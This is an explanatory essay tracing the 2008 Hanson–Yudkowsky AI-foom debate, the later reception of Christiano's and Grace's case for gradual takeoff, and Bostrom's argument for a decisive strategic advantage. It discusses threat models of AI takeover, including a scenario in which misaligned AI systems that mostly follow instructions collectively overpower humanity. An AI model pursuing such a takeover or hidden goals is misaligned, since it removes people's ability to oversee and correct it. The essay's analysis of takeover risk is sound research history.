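# Why arguments for continuous AI progress took a decade to gain acceptance after the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

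## What was the 2008 debate about, and who took part?

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, or AI-foom debate, was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how powerful artificial intelligence would arrive. Both expected it to transform the world. Yudkowsky thought a single project could well improve its AI so fast, and with so little outside help, that it would outgrow the rest of the world, a process half-jokingly called "foom". Hanson thought AI would arrive as most technology does, through many groups that trade with and copy from one another.

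For about ten years after the debate, most people who worried about the dangers of AI kept expecting something like foom. Then, in 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies past technological change, made a related case for gradual progress, and many of these people changed their minds. The delay was a mistake only if the gradual view is better, so judging the delay requires judging the arguments.

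Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level, or at least economically important, to far beyond human ability. The most commonly proposed driver of takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world. Hanson expected whole brain emulations, or "ems", to come before hand-designed AGI. An em is a computer simulation of a particular human brain, which its owner could copy like any other software.

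### The debaters, the blog and its readers

Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and was a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was about twenty, to speed up the development of AI. He then began to fear that AI would endanger everybody, and by 2005 the institute was in Silicon Valley and working on that danger, which scientists in the field largely ignored. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013.

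Hanson and Yudkowsky were the main writers of *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog about human rationality that began in November 2006. A year before the debate, in *Overcoming Bias After One Year*, Hanson reported half a million visits, over twelve thousand comments and a rank of 7,946th among all blogs. He also wondered whether to continue, since ideas put "out there" on a blog might not have "much chance to be built on by others". Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009, and his own page about the blog puts its traffic in those years at about a quarter of a million page views a month.

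Far fewer people followed the argument over weeks than the blog's page views would suggest. Scott Alexander, then a new reader and later the community's best-known blogger, recalls "thousands of blog readers" in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). In February 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and many of the readers followed him. That spring, 166 people answered LessWrong's first survey, with a median age of 25; by 2016 about three thousand did. The debate's audience was therefore a few thousand people at most, and its committed core may have numbered in the hundreds.

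Hanson opened on 12 November 2008 with a post about an imaginary firm, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private until it can "take over the world". He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky replied in the comments and then in long posts. The economist James Miller and the researcher Carl Shulman wrote guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Dai and Crowley, lists subjects including the chance of a "hard" takeoff, whole brain emulation, recursive self-improvement, and the need for a theory of "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's term for what would make an AI's goals and behaviour good for people.

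Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. Two years later MIRI published the exchange as a free book of some 730 pages. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints more than fifty of the posts with selected comments, and adds a transcript of the 2011 debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a new technical report by Yudkowsky. Among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits, the debate has what Alexander calls "a kind of iconic status", comparable to the Lincoln–Douglas debates.

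The opinions of so few people matter mostly because of where they, and the people they influenced, went to work. AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing grave harm, grew in large part out of this circle. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Yudkowsky and to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. It then follows their worries into the technical agenda of a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where, for example, the fear of a machine too clever to supervise became the problem of "scalable oversight". *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions held the community together while its members spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

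*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) credits Yudkowsky with shaping the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI, inspiring one of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and helping DeepMind reach Thiel. Yet Yudkowsky had come to think that building such AI systems might kill everyone.

The circle also did most of its thinking outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding academia's drawbacks but perhaps also losing some of its strengths. There was little journal literature on takeoff in particular, so a view that prevailed on two websites could become the working assumption of a research field without peer review.

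### Speed, continuity and locality

People used "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff" to answer three different questions, about speed, continuity and locality, and the 2008 debate did not keep them separate. Speed is how long the change takes, whether hours, years or decades. A takeoff is continuous if each system is only somewhat better than the ones before it, and discontinuous if some system is well above the past trend. Locality is how much the progress happens inside one project rather than across the whole economy.

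The answers to these questions can vary independently, up to a point. A discovery printed in an open journal could produce a jump without giving any one laboratory a lead, since every laboratory would use it within weeks. Progress without jumps can still be over very quickly. If it is quick enough, it may also be local, because a company that is six months ahead of its rivals and can keep a secret for that long has a modest lead when AI improves slowly and possibly a decisive one when it improves fast.

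The main disagreement in 2008 was about locality. Hanson denied that any one team would control the explosive growth. Hanson's UberTool story is about one firm against the world, and when Hanson listed the factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others in a post titled "Friendliness Factors", Yudkowsky complained that it should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Their views on timing were closer than later retellings suggest. Alexander describes Hanson as expecting gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. That fits the period Hanson expected before people could copy human minds onto computers, but Hanson thought the labour market and the economy would change quickly after that, and titled one post in the debate "Emulations Go Foom".

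| | Speed: how long by the calendar? | Continuity: are there jumps? | Locality: does one project capture it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting | Yes, abilities leap once AI crosses some threshold | Yes, very likely |
| Hanson | A long build-up, then rapid economic change once emulations are cheap | Few, because progress mostly adds up from many small insights | No, many firms trade and copy |
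| Christiano | A few years | Few, because a weaker version of a system comes before a stronger one | Probably not, though big states and companies carry great weight |

The table simplifies some positions. Yudkowsky expects AI progress to be fundamentally discontinuous, but he also argues that this may not matter much, because even if progress looked smooth in hindsight to someone who knew which quantity to plot, the abilities people care about might not improve smoothly at the time. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so Alexander calls him the "holder of the gradualist torch" only in a relative sense.

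The word "slow" causes the most confusion. In Christiano's sense, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every twenty-five years, or grows a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19 percent a year, a rate the world economy as a whole has never approached, and in a slow takeoff this would happen before the one-year doubling.

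A comment under the LessWrong post *A Slow Takeoff Might Still Look Fast* gives an example. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within one year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 of human output, a little over 1 percent, so the total rose from about one unit to two over those four years. Some ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet people would have seen AI grow from about 1 percent of the economy to three quarters of it in five years.

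Alexander had also used the phrase "slow AI takeoff", and later made amends for it in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, which compares gradual AI progress to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous at every point but which one still would not want to ski down. It discusses a report for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, in which Tom Davidson measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within a year after that. Gradualists in this debate therefore usually expect a few very eventful years. Hardly any participants on either side expected the decades of adjustment that the word "gradual" suggests.

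### What hangs on the answer

If the extreme form of Yudkowsky's view is right, there would be little warning. Shortly before transformative AI arrived, most experts might still say it was thirty years off. The theory for keeping it safe would have to be complete beforehand, and researchers would have to develop that theory without a slightly weaker system to test it on. Whoever built the first such AI would decide the future alone, provided they could control it. The competence and good intentions of that one team would therefore matter more than any law, and a small institute in Berkeley would have a reason to work on the mathematics of safe goals years before anyone could build such an AI.

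On the gradual view, people see trouble coming. They can test systems a little below human level, watch how these misbehave, and bring in governments while there is still time, so nobody has to get every detail right in advance. But the outcome depends on competition among companies and states, which people have many chances to influence but no single actor controls. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less effort they should put into perfecting technical details ahead of time, and the more into building the capacity to steer governments and companies.

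That is broadly right, though each of these consequences depends on a different mix of speed, continuity and locality. Even without sudden jumps, people may not get a useful warning. If the whole climb takes a few months, they may recognise the danger but have no time to act on it. If it takes a very long time, they may get used to each small change and never feel alarmed. The chance to correct mistakes also depends on more than continuity. A continuous takeoff that is over quickly leaves human institutions far behind, but it also produces AI systems just below the dangerous level, which might do a great deal of safety research in a short time. Whether one actor or many will matter depends mainly on locality, subject to the proviso about short leads and secrets.

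People who expect a gradual takeoff don't necessarily expect a safe one. Both sides agreed that there would be trouble, and they disagreed about what kind to prepare for. Raemon, a LessWrong writer whom Alexander quotes, thinks a gradual takeoff may be more frightening than a sudden one, because the world would keep changing after people made their plans, and fairly unremarkable AI systems could get out of control and kill everyone before a superintelligence appeared.

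### Dates

- November 2008: Hanson's UberTool post opens the debate on Overcoming Bias.
- February 2009: Yudkowsky launches LessWrong.
- June 2011: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate in person at Jane Street Capital.
- 2013: MIRI publishes the debate as a book, with Yudkowsky's report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 24 February 2018: Christiano publishes the essay *Takeoff Speeds* and points readers to AI Impacts on the same topic.
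- 14 September 2021: Yudkowsky and Christiano argue over that essay in a live online chat.
- Early 2022: Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on a bet about how soon AI will win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

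## How little headway did Hanson's arguments make before 2018?

The evidence that Hanson persuaded few of the people who worried about AI between 2009 and 2017 is mostly what those people said, published and took for granted. There was one vote, at the Jane Street debate in June 2011, but the voters were the audience at a trading firm's private event, not the people working on AI risk.

### The vote at Jane Street

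Yudkowsky defended the motion that whoever moves first in an intelligence explosion will soon hold a much bigger share of the new world than the pioneers of farming or industry held of theirs. Hanson opposed it. Before the debate, 45 people agreed with the motion and 40 disagreed. Afterwards, 32 agreed and 33 disagreed.

Hanson therefore "won" (the quotation marks are his), and he added that contrarians usually win such debates. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific". The audience was about evenly divided both before and after the debate. In the LessWrong thread *Hanson debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a commenter pointed out that the margin had moved by only six votes while twenty votes had disappeared, so it was hard to say that either man had won.

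The thread was divided too. One commenter, who admitted leaning against Yudkowsky from the start, found Hanson "hugely more effective". Another thought the motion obviously true, since Google and Facebook already held more of the world than any farmer or industrialist had. A third thought Hanson would have talked differently about intelligence if he had known the formal work on defining it.

At Jane Street Hanson and Yudkowsky went straight to their main disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights, each the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, to build a human-level machine. He said the number was "definitely not one" and "not a thousand." Hanson thought the power of a mind lay mostly in its content, meaning the things it knows and the routines it can run, and only a little in its architecture. He compared a mind to New York.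 Somebody could build a better-planned city in the desert, but hardly anyone would move there, because New York's value comes from the millions of people doing particular things there.

Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans and know some things humans don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, yet there is no science in which they do better. He thought they couldn't compete at all because they lacked a little of the human brain's architecture. Hanson agreed that something had set humans apart, and thought it was the ability to pass on culture through language. But he argued that a machine in a basement would need further changes as powerful as that one to gain a similar lead, and its owner would have to be the only person who had them. Fast chips and editable code did not count, since every rival would have those too.

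In response to a questioner, Hanson and Yudkowsky then agreed that, if all other speeds stay the same, a local takeover is more likely the faster AI goes from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability. The number of missing insights mattered so much to both of them because many small insights take a long time to collect and leak to competitors along the way, while a single large one might stay with one team. Neither had a way to count the missing insights. When Hanson said that most senior AI researchers agreed with him, Yudkowsky replied that he would like to see that poll.

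### MIRI publishes the argument

Hanson's opponents engaged with his arguments. In the spring of 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, asked Kaj Sotala to summarise and analyse the debate, and Dai and Crowley record that Sotala had a draft by November. The final version, in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, lists six points of agreement, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that somebody should be working on making it friendly. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 percent and Yudkowsky above 10 percent.

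Someone could give foom a 15 percent chance, think Hanson's scenario more likely, and still spend a career preparing for foom because it would be so much worse. An outsider trying to judge how widely Hanson's arguments had been accepted could easily mistake that person for a convinced follower of Yudkowsky.

Sotala did not accept Yudkowsky's argument uncritically either. The argument relied on "optimization power", the ability of a process to hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. Yudkowsky held that evolution has this power but star formation lacks it, because one star's success does not shape the next star. Sotala objected that stars do form out of what earlier processes left behind, and said the distinction needed more rigour.

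Hanson and Yudkowsky had grown tired of each other's methods. In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each side picks a favourite historical analogy and refuses to leave it. He said Hanson's was the farming and industrial revolutions, adding, "I've never been able to persuade him otherwise". He said he could have a conversation with Bostrom because Bostrom would discuss how a particular design would work.

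Hanson replied in February 2013 that he had never believed in one true analogy. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the past few million years, but the overall growth rate had risen suddenly and stayed up only three times, with humans, farming and industry. He therefore thought one more new factor, such as a machine that can edit its own design, was unlikely to cause another such rise unless there was some special reason to expect it. When looking for such a reason, he trusted categories from the economics of growth, which many people had tested on real cases, over concepts that Yudkowsky had made up for the occasion.

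Yudkowsky's longest answer was the 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It moved partway toward Hanson's method by treating the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good had proposed in the 1960s, as a question about returns on investment: how much ability does a mind gain when it uses its ability to improve minds? Suppose an AI becomes 10 percent more capable and uses the gain to redesign itself. If the redesign adds another 12 percent, and each later round adds more, growth keeps accelerating. If it adds only 5 percent, and the gains keep halving each round, progress stalls when the AI is about a fifth more capable than it was at the start.

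Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down such curves and identify which ones the historical record rules out, using evidence such as human evolution and chess programs. He treated whether an explosion would be local as a separate question. In making this proposal, he conceded that the subject needed formal models and lacked them. He kept his conclusion, though, and an economist could fairly have objected that the report proposed this work without doing it.

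Outside the circle, the book won Hanson at least one partial ally, the economist Bryan Caplan. Writing on Econlib in 2013, Caplan agreed "conditionally" that if superintelligence came, it would come gradually and in a decentralised way. But he was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all, and gave reasons for not taking an interest in the subject. People who agreed with Hanson for Caplan's reasons were not going to join the field and change the views of those in it.

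In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sympathetic critics of MIRI from effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics and later a founder of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) lists twelve disagreements from the meeting, ranging from whether statistical methods can make an AI safe to whether academics are useful. None mentions Hanson, and only one directly concerns the pace of development. Karnofsky thought many of the hardest safety problems could wait until better AI tools could help, and Yudkowsky replied that progress might be too fast for that.

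Karnofsky's position fits a gradual takeoff much better than a sudden one, but he presented it as a point about research priorities. Steinhardt disagreed with Yudkowsky about a good deal, but also doubted that AIs below human level would do much to speed up the development of later AIs, which is nearly the opposite of what Christiano argued in 2018. So by 2013 some able people had rejected much of MIRI's outlook without adopting Hanson's.

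### *Superintelligence* and the single project

In the transcript of that meeting (MIRI 2013), Muehlhauser mentions starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book came out in 2014 and became the standard statement of the case for worrying about AI. If Hanson's objection had had any influence, it should show in Bostrom's chapter on takeoff.

Bostrom sorts takeoffs by length. A fast one lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. Christiano's "slow" takeoff, which lasts a few eventful years, would count as moderate on this scale. On duration alone, then, Bostrom's position was compatible with much of what people later took to be a rival view.

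The reasoning runs through one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While human engineers supply most of the effort, and both effort and recalcitrance are constant, intelligence rises linearly. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, effort grows with intelligence, and growth becomes exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as the machine gets smarter, growth is faster still, and if it halves with every doubling of intelligence, the formula has intelligence reaching infinity in a finite time. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level, because a machine that could read might quickly absorb the whole internet, and its owners could buy more hardware.

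The equation could apply to the whole world's AI industry as well as to a single project. Bostrom introduces locality with what he calls the crossover, the point past which a system contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do. He expected that, without extensive collaboration beforehand, a single project would go through the transition alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compared this to nuclear weapons and rockets, where years passed between the first country's success and the next one's.

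Much of Bostrom's book depends on the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all others. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (4)* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher lists this as the first of three theses behind Bostrom's argument for doom. The other two are that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that many different goals would lead it to grab the same resources. Without the first thesis, a badly designed AI is still dangerous, but it has to deal with rivals, customers and police.

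Hanson read the book that summer, along with a few dozen reviews. Only two, both by Goodreads readers, raised his objection, which he wrote made it look as if "I'm the one with the problem". He asked how a project using a tiny fraction of the world's resources could out-innovate everyone else combined. He argued that using better software to make still better software would work nearly as well outside the project as inside it. Keeping its discoveries secret would stop others from building on them, but the project would also give up the income from selling them. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal, and who pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

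In November Hanson added that Bostrom gave no argument for expecting foom and just assumed that readers found it likely enough to be worth three hundred pages. This is too harsh on the chapter about speed, where Bostrom does argue for falling recalcitrance and rising effort, but it is more accurate about locality, which is what Hanson cared about.

MIRI's own reading group did discuss the objection that autumn. Grace announced on LessWrong, in *Superintelligence reading group*, that she would run weekly discussions of the book on the institute's behalf. When the group reached the takeoff chapter, in *Superintelligence 6*, she laid out Bostrom's argument in ten steps, several of which he had left unstated, and wrote, "I personally don't think it holds". She most doubted the step that took a project from human level to the crossover.

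In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent better at finding things. Its employees might spend 0.5 percent of their working time searching, so the improvement would save them 0.05 percent of their working time, and the next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. To approach the crossover, Google would have to supply nearly everything its staff used, including their meals and transport. In a simple model that accompanied the example, a project that starts at a tenth of the world's size and relies mostly on outside help reaches the crossover only when it has grown as large as the world.

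One commenter under the post made an argument that would be familiar four years later. The commenter asked why, if a human-level machine could gain so much from reading the internet, its stupider predecessors had not already read it. Likewise, if hardware was cheap, the builders would surely have bought it long before. Someone replied that perhaps a machine below human level cannot read at all, but conceded that this only moved the jump in ability without explaining it.

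A week later, the group discussed decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), and Christiano was among the commenters. So Grace and Christiano, the two people who would make the case for gradual progress in 2018, were already discussing these chapters publicly in 2014, on the main website of the people they would later persuade.

### What people in the group reported

Two statements from February 2018 are the best direct evidence of opinion at the end of the period. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that the debate "has been disappointing in terms of anyone changing anyone else's mind". She meant the years of argument among people worried about AI over whether a small group, or an AI, could take over the world. She did not single out the 2008 exchange, though people often quote the line as a verdict on Hanson and Yudkowsky. She also thought that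 many who had considered the matter expected a local takeoff "with at least substantial probability", and supposed that she must be missing something, since none of the arguments on her list convinced her.

Christiano wrote the same month that lots of people in AI safety strongly opposed his view, and that he did not feel he really understood theirs. Both he and Grace knew the field well, and neither had much to gain from describing themselves as outnumbered. But they were giving impressions and cited no poll, and "a lot of people" with "substantial probability" could mean anything from a large majority who were sure of foom to a divided field that took it seriously. A LessWrong commenter had asked for a poll on the question in 2011, in the thread about Jane Street. Surveys of AI researchers in general are no substitute, because most of those researchers were not in the group whose opinion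 matters here.

One reader later said that Christiano's essay had moved them "quite strongly" towards continuous takeoff, and that they had started "from a position of ignorance". Some of the people who came to accept continuous takeoff in 2018 may therefore have had no earlier view on the question.

### Gradualists before 2018

The strongest evidence that Hanson's arguments were not ignored for a decade is how early some people inside the circle made the gradualist case. Grace published *How far can AI jump?* in 2009, within a year of the debate, after attending the annual Singularity Summit organised by Yudkowsky's institute. She reasoned that to take over the world, a project must at some point get far ahead, either through one large jump or by growing slightly faster than everyone else for a very long time. But nobody sustains faster growth for that long by luck. The project would need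 an advantage that no rival could match, and gaining one would amount to a large jump.

She then asked why anyone should expect one. No human invention had ever put one group permanently out of reach, because people share information. She imagined somebody predicting, before writing existed, that its inventor would store up all the world's knowledge and rule, when an inventor who kept writing secret would have had very little to read because nobody else could write.

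She granted that human-level AI would be an enormous advance on the technology of 2009, but argued that people would not necessarily make that advance all at once. She also argued that an AI that could improve itself without limit would probably come after AIs that could improve themselves a little. Her first point is Hanson's case about sharing and secrecy, and her second is very nearly what Christiano would argue in 2018.

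Carl Shulman's two guest posts from 2008 are harder to interpret. They show that someone close to Yudkowsky took Hanson's picture seriously and argued within it, but without accepting his conclusion. Shulman, whose first post was titled "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", argued that Hanson's own scenario might produce a concentrated takeover. Yudkowsky summarized the analysis at Jane Street by saying that a firm whose emulations ran 10 percent faster than its rivals' would soon have the whole market. Hanson answered that a small edge in one respect rarely wins everything. Yudkowsky mentioned a study in which factories differed in productivity by a factor of five and the worst still took ten years to close, and he conceded the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient".

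Yudkowsky himself later recalled considerable support for Hanson. In 2021, while negotiating possible bets with Christiano, he put Christiano in a "more clueful class" than many early effective altruists "who mm-hmmmed along with Robin Hanson on AI". He also excluded Amodei from the group that had mm-hmmmed along. He made the remark in irritation, thirteen years after the debate, about people he thought had been wrong, and he gave no names or numbers. Still, he had little reason to invent support for his opponent. If he was right, Hanson had a following among effective altruists, made up of those who saw less reason to hurry into AI safety.

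A selection effect would distort any attempt to measure the uptake of Hanson's arguments. People who found him convincing, and concluded that a small institute in Berkeley was not going to determine the future, would tend to work on something else. The people who stayed, whose opinions Grace and Christiano were describing in 2018, had therefore stayed to some extent because they disagreed with him.

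Much of the remaining argument happened in private. Grace noted in 2018 that the evidence on sudden progress often seemed to be found in personal conversations, and someone at MIRI recalled strategy meetings that kept arriving at arguments Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more. Private doubts about foom could have been fairly common without anyone being able to tell.

Hanson kept arguing his case. Besides the posts of 2011, 2013 and 2014, he contributed a short reply to Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in the academic anthology *Singularity Hypotheses*. A LessWrong writer who reprinted it years later, in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"*, called it the response in the volume that had stuck with them most, but added that they were not endorsing it. In October 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again, this time over DeepMind's Go-playing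 program AlphaGo Zero.

So the claim of slow uptake holds in a moderate form. The field's most influential book relied on the idea of a single leading project and gave little space to the best-known objection. The people who set the field's agenda still worked on the assumption of foom, or at least a large chance of it, and few of them publicly credited Hanson with changing their minds. They had heard his case, since his opponents commissioned a summary of it, published it and gave it away. At least one insider, Grace, had been making much the same argument on her own blog since 2009. There is too little testimony to estimate how many others agreed.

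## Why did the arguments fail to persuade for so long?

Most of the people who set the field's direction knew Hanson's case by 2013 and still didn't adopt it. Five explanations concern the arguments themselves and how readers heard them. In order of how well the evidence supports them, strongest first:

1. Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees with humans had no answer that readers found convincing. This rests on testimony, since several readers later said that a new answer had moved them.
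2. People heard "slow" as "safe", and Hanson himself thought most safety work should wait. Testimony shows how people understood the word. That this kept them from agreeing is mostly inference.
3. Nobody could observe anything between 2008 and 2012 that clearly favoured one view over the other. This is inference from what Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote.
4. Hanson's case came bundled with emulations, messy minds and a very distant AGI. There is a little testimony that the bundle looked odd, and only inference that it cost him support.
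5. Hanson reasoned from past cases and Yudkowsky from mechanisms. Both men's own words show that this divided them. Its effect on readers is inference.

Nearly all the testimony dates from 2018 or later and comes from people who chose to write about the subject online. Nobody seems to have asked readers in 2010 why Hanson hadn't persuaded them.

### Chimpanzees and humans

In a December 2008 exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky wrote that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and that most of the architecture seems to be the same. He also saw no sign that turning a chimp brain into a human one had taken a thousand times as much natural selection as making the chimp brain. A fairly small change had apparently produced a species that builds nuclear reactors, so a similarly small change to an AI might have an equally large effect.

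In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander applies the timescale of evolution to AI research. If animal evolution began 500 million years ago, and the change from chimps to humans took the last seven million, then the same fraction of the history of AI research, which started in 1955, is about one year. Alexander calls this a "very very unlikely and forced" way to compare the two, but it shows why the example worried people. A chimp-level AI would add almost nothing to the economy, and on this schedule a human-level one would follow a year later.

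If this argument kept readers from being persuaded, we would expect them to have found Hanson's answer to it weak and to have changed their minds when somebody offered a better answer.

In 2008 Hanson objected that a factor of four in brain size was far too little to show that natural selection doesn't run into diminishing returns. This disputed Yudkowsky's inference but didn't explain human success. Hanson attributed that success to culture, as he had argued at Jane Street, and explained how in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in September 2019. He argued that to copy a skill, an animal has to watch another, map what it sees onto its own body, and control its hands finely enough to do the same. Chimps are not quite good enough at these things. Our ancestors got modestly better at them, and at making distinct sounds, until they crossed a threshold and their discoveries began to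 accumulate. Hanson saw no need for a new brain architecture, and said he was deferring to the research literature.

This may well be correct, but it still means that a few modest improvements carried an unremarkable ape across a threshold, after which it took over the planet. Someone who believed in foom could accept that and expect AI to have a threshold of its own. To block that conclusion, Hanson needed his further argument that any AI project's rivals could draw on the same human culture, but that argument is about locality and doesn't show that ability won't jump.

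Christiano answered in 2018 that evolution had never selected chimps for making technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness throughout. One reader wrote that this part of the essay had shifted them the most towards continuous takeoff, because they hadn't noticed how little chimps were "being optimised for general intelligence". Another called the point new. The moderator who promoted the post on LessWrong said it seemed to have surprised many people, including the moderator. Alexander wrote in 2022 that Christiano had shown that the comparison between chimps and humans shouldn't carry much weight. Christiano himself had described the comparison as the best argument on the other side.

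This explanation has more direct support than any other, but that support comes from only a handful of people, and some readers became more skeptical. One, who already knew Christiano's view, became less confident in continuous takeoff because they had expected such a careful essay to contain better arguments. Another asked about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was vastly better at technical work than other people even though his brain was about the same size. Christiano thought his answer about chimps covered this case too, though somewhat less well, because evolution comes closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimps.

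Yudkowsky's side could also use the premise that evolution barely selected for engineering ability. In 2019 a commenter under the LessWrong post *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* asked why Christiano's point had gone "largely unnoticed", and guessed that people had confused it with the well-known bad argument that intelligence doesn't give anyone much power. A commenter who wrote for MIRI replied that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had said much the same thing when explaining why they expected a *fast* takeoff. If the premise is right, a mind no cleverer than a crow, but designed for engineering, might beat humans at it. That makes powerful AI look closer, but it doesn't settle whether progress will be smooth.

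In 2018, readers got an answer that satisfied them, though it was not a refutation. It relied only on facts that were available in 2008. The lack of this answer in the gradualist case explains why people didn't change their minds, but someone could have supplied it at any time in those ten years, and apparently nobody did so in a way that readers noticed.

### Hearing "slow" as "safe"

In 2018, several commenters on Christiano's essay described what they had previously thought "slow takeoff" meant. One wrote that the phrase normally came with a vague sense that there was no need to worry, because our usual institutions would handle it. Another had associated it with views that underestimate how capable AI could become. This reader, who had also been moved by the chimpanzee section, said the essay's other key point was that a slow takeoff means more change, sooner.

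A third commenter said "slow takeoff" brought to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades and society has had plenty of time to adapt. This commenter had always called a takeoff of a few years "fast" because institutions could not prepare in that time. Someone who used the terms this way could expect nearly the same timeline as Christiano and still count as an opponent of slow takeoff.

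Raemon, who took part in that discussion and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead, was still complaining about the term "slow takeoff" years later. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), Raemon recalls having long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more time, and says the term had "wasted a ton of time" on LessWrong. A commenter replied that slow takeoff had seemed like a reason for optimism, since people could fix things as AI gradually grew more powerful.

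The word "slow" probably hurt the case for continuous progress mainly after 2014, when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defined a slow takeoff as one lasting decades or centuries. In 2008, "slow" was not yet the label for Hanson's side.

The link between slow and safe wasn't just a mistake, either. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in a piece for the Future of Humanity Institute, gave reasons to think that a good outcome is likelier in a slow takeoff. One was that researchers today don't know what form AI will take, so some of their work may prove useless. A slow takeoff would give them a period when they understood the threat much better, and work done then could be worth several times as much. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that people generally treat slow takeoff as the safer option, and concludes that it probably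 is safer overall, though not unambiguously.

It took some work to explain how a gradual takeoff could still end badly, and people were still doing so in 2019. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argued that dealing with problems as they come up is "much more viable" if takeoff is continuous. A commenter replied with a scenario in which this approach fails. Suppose developers can build very capable AI systems with bad goals, none of them strong enough to win alone. Each system makes money because it mostly follows instructions, and deploying one more adds only a little to the total danger, so every company keeps deploying more until the systems together are stronger than everyone else. A reader in 2012 who had not seen such a scenario could reasonably have thought there was little to worry about if Hanson was right.

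Hanson came close to saying so. In 2008 he had called machine intelligence "well worth considering now", and he told the Jane Street audience that somebody should be working on Yudkowsky's scenario. But in 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was the wrong time to put much effort into the risk. He argued that people who wait know more about the problem and have more resources, so anyone who wants to act early has to show that the case is an exception. Foom would be an exception, because if AI appears suddenly in one place and nobody can influence it afterwards, all the work has to be done beforehand. Hanson noticed that people had been backing away from foom, and said he hadn't heard many other reasons for starting early.

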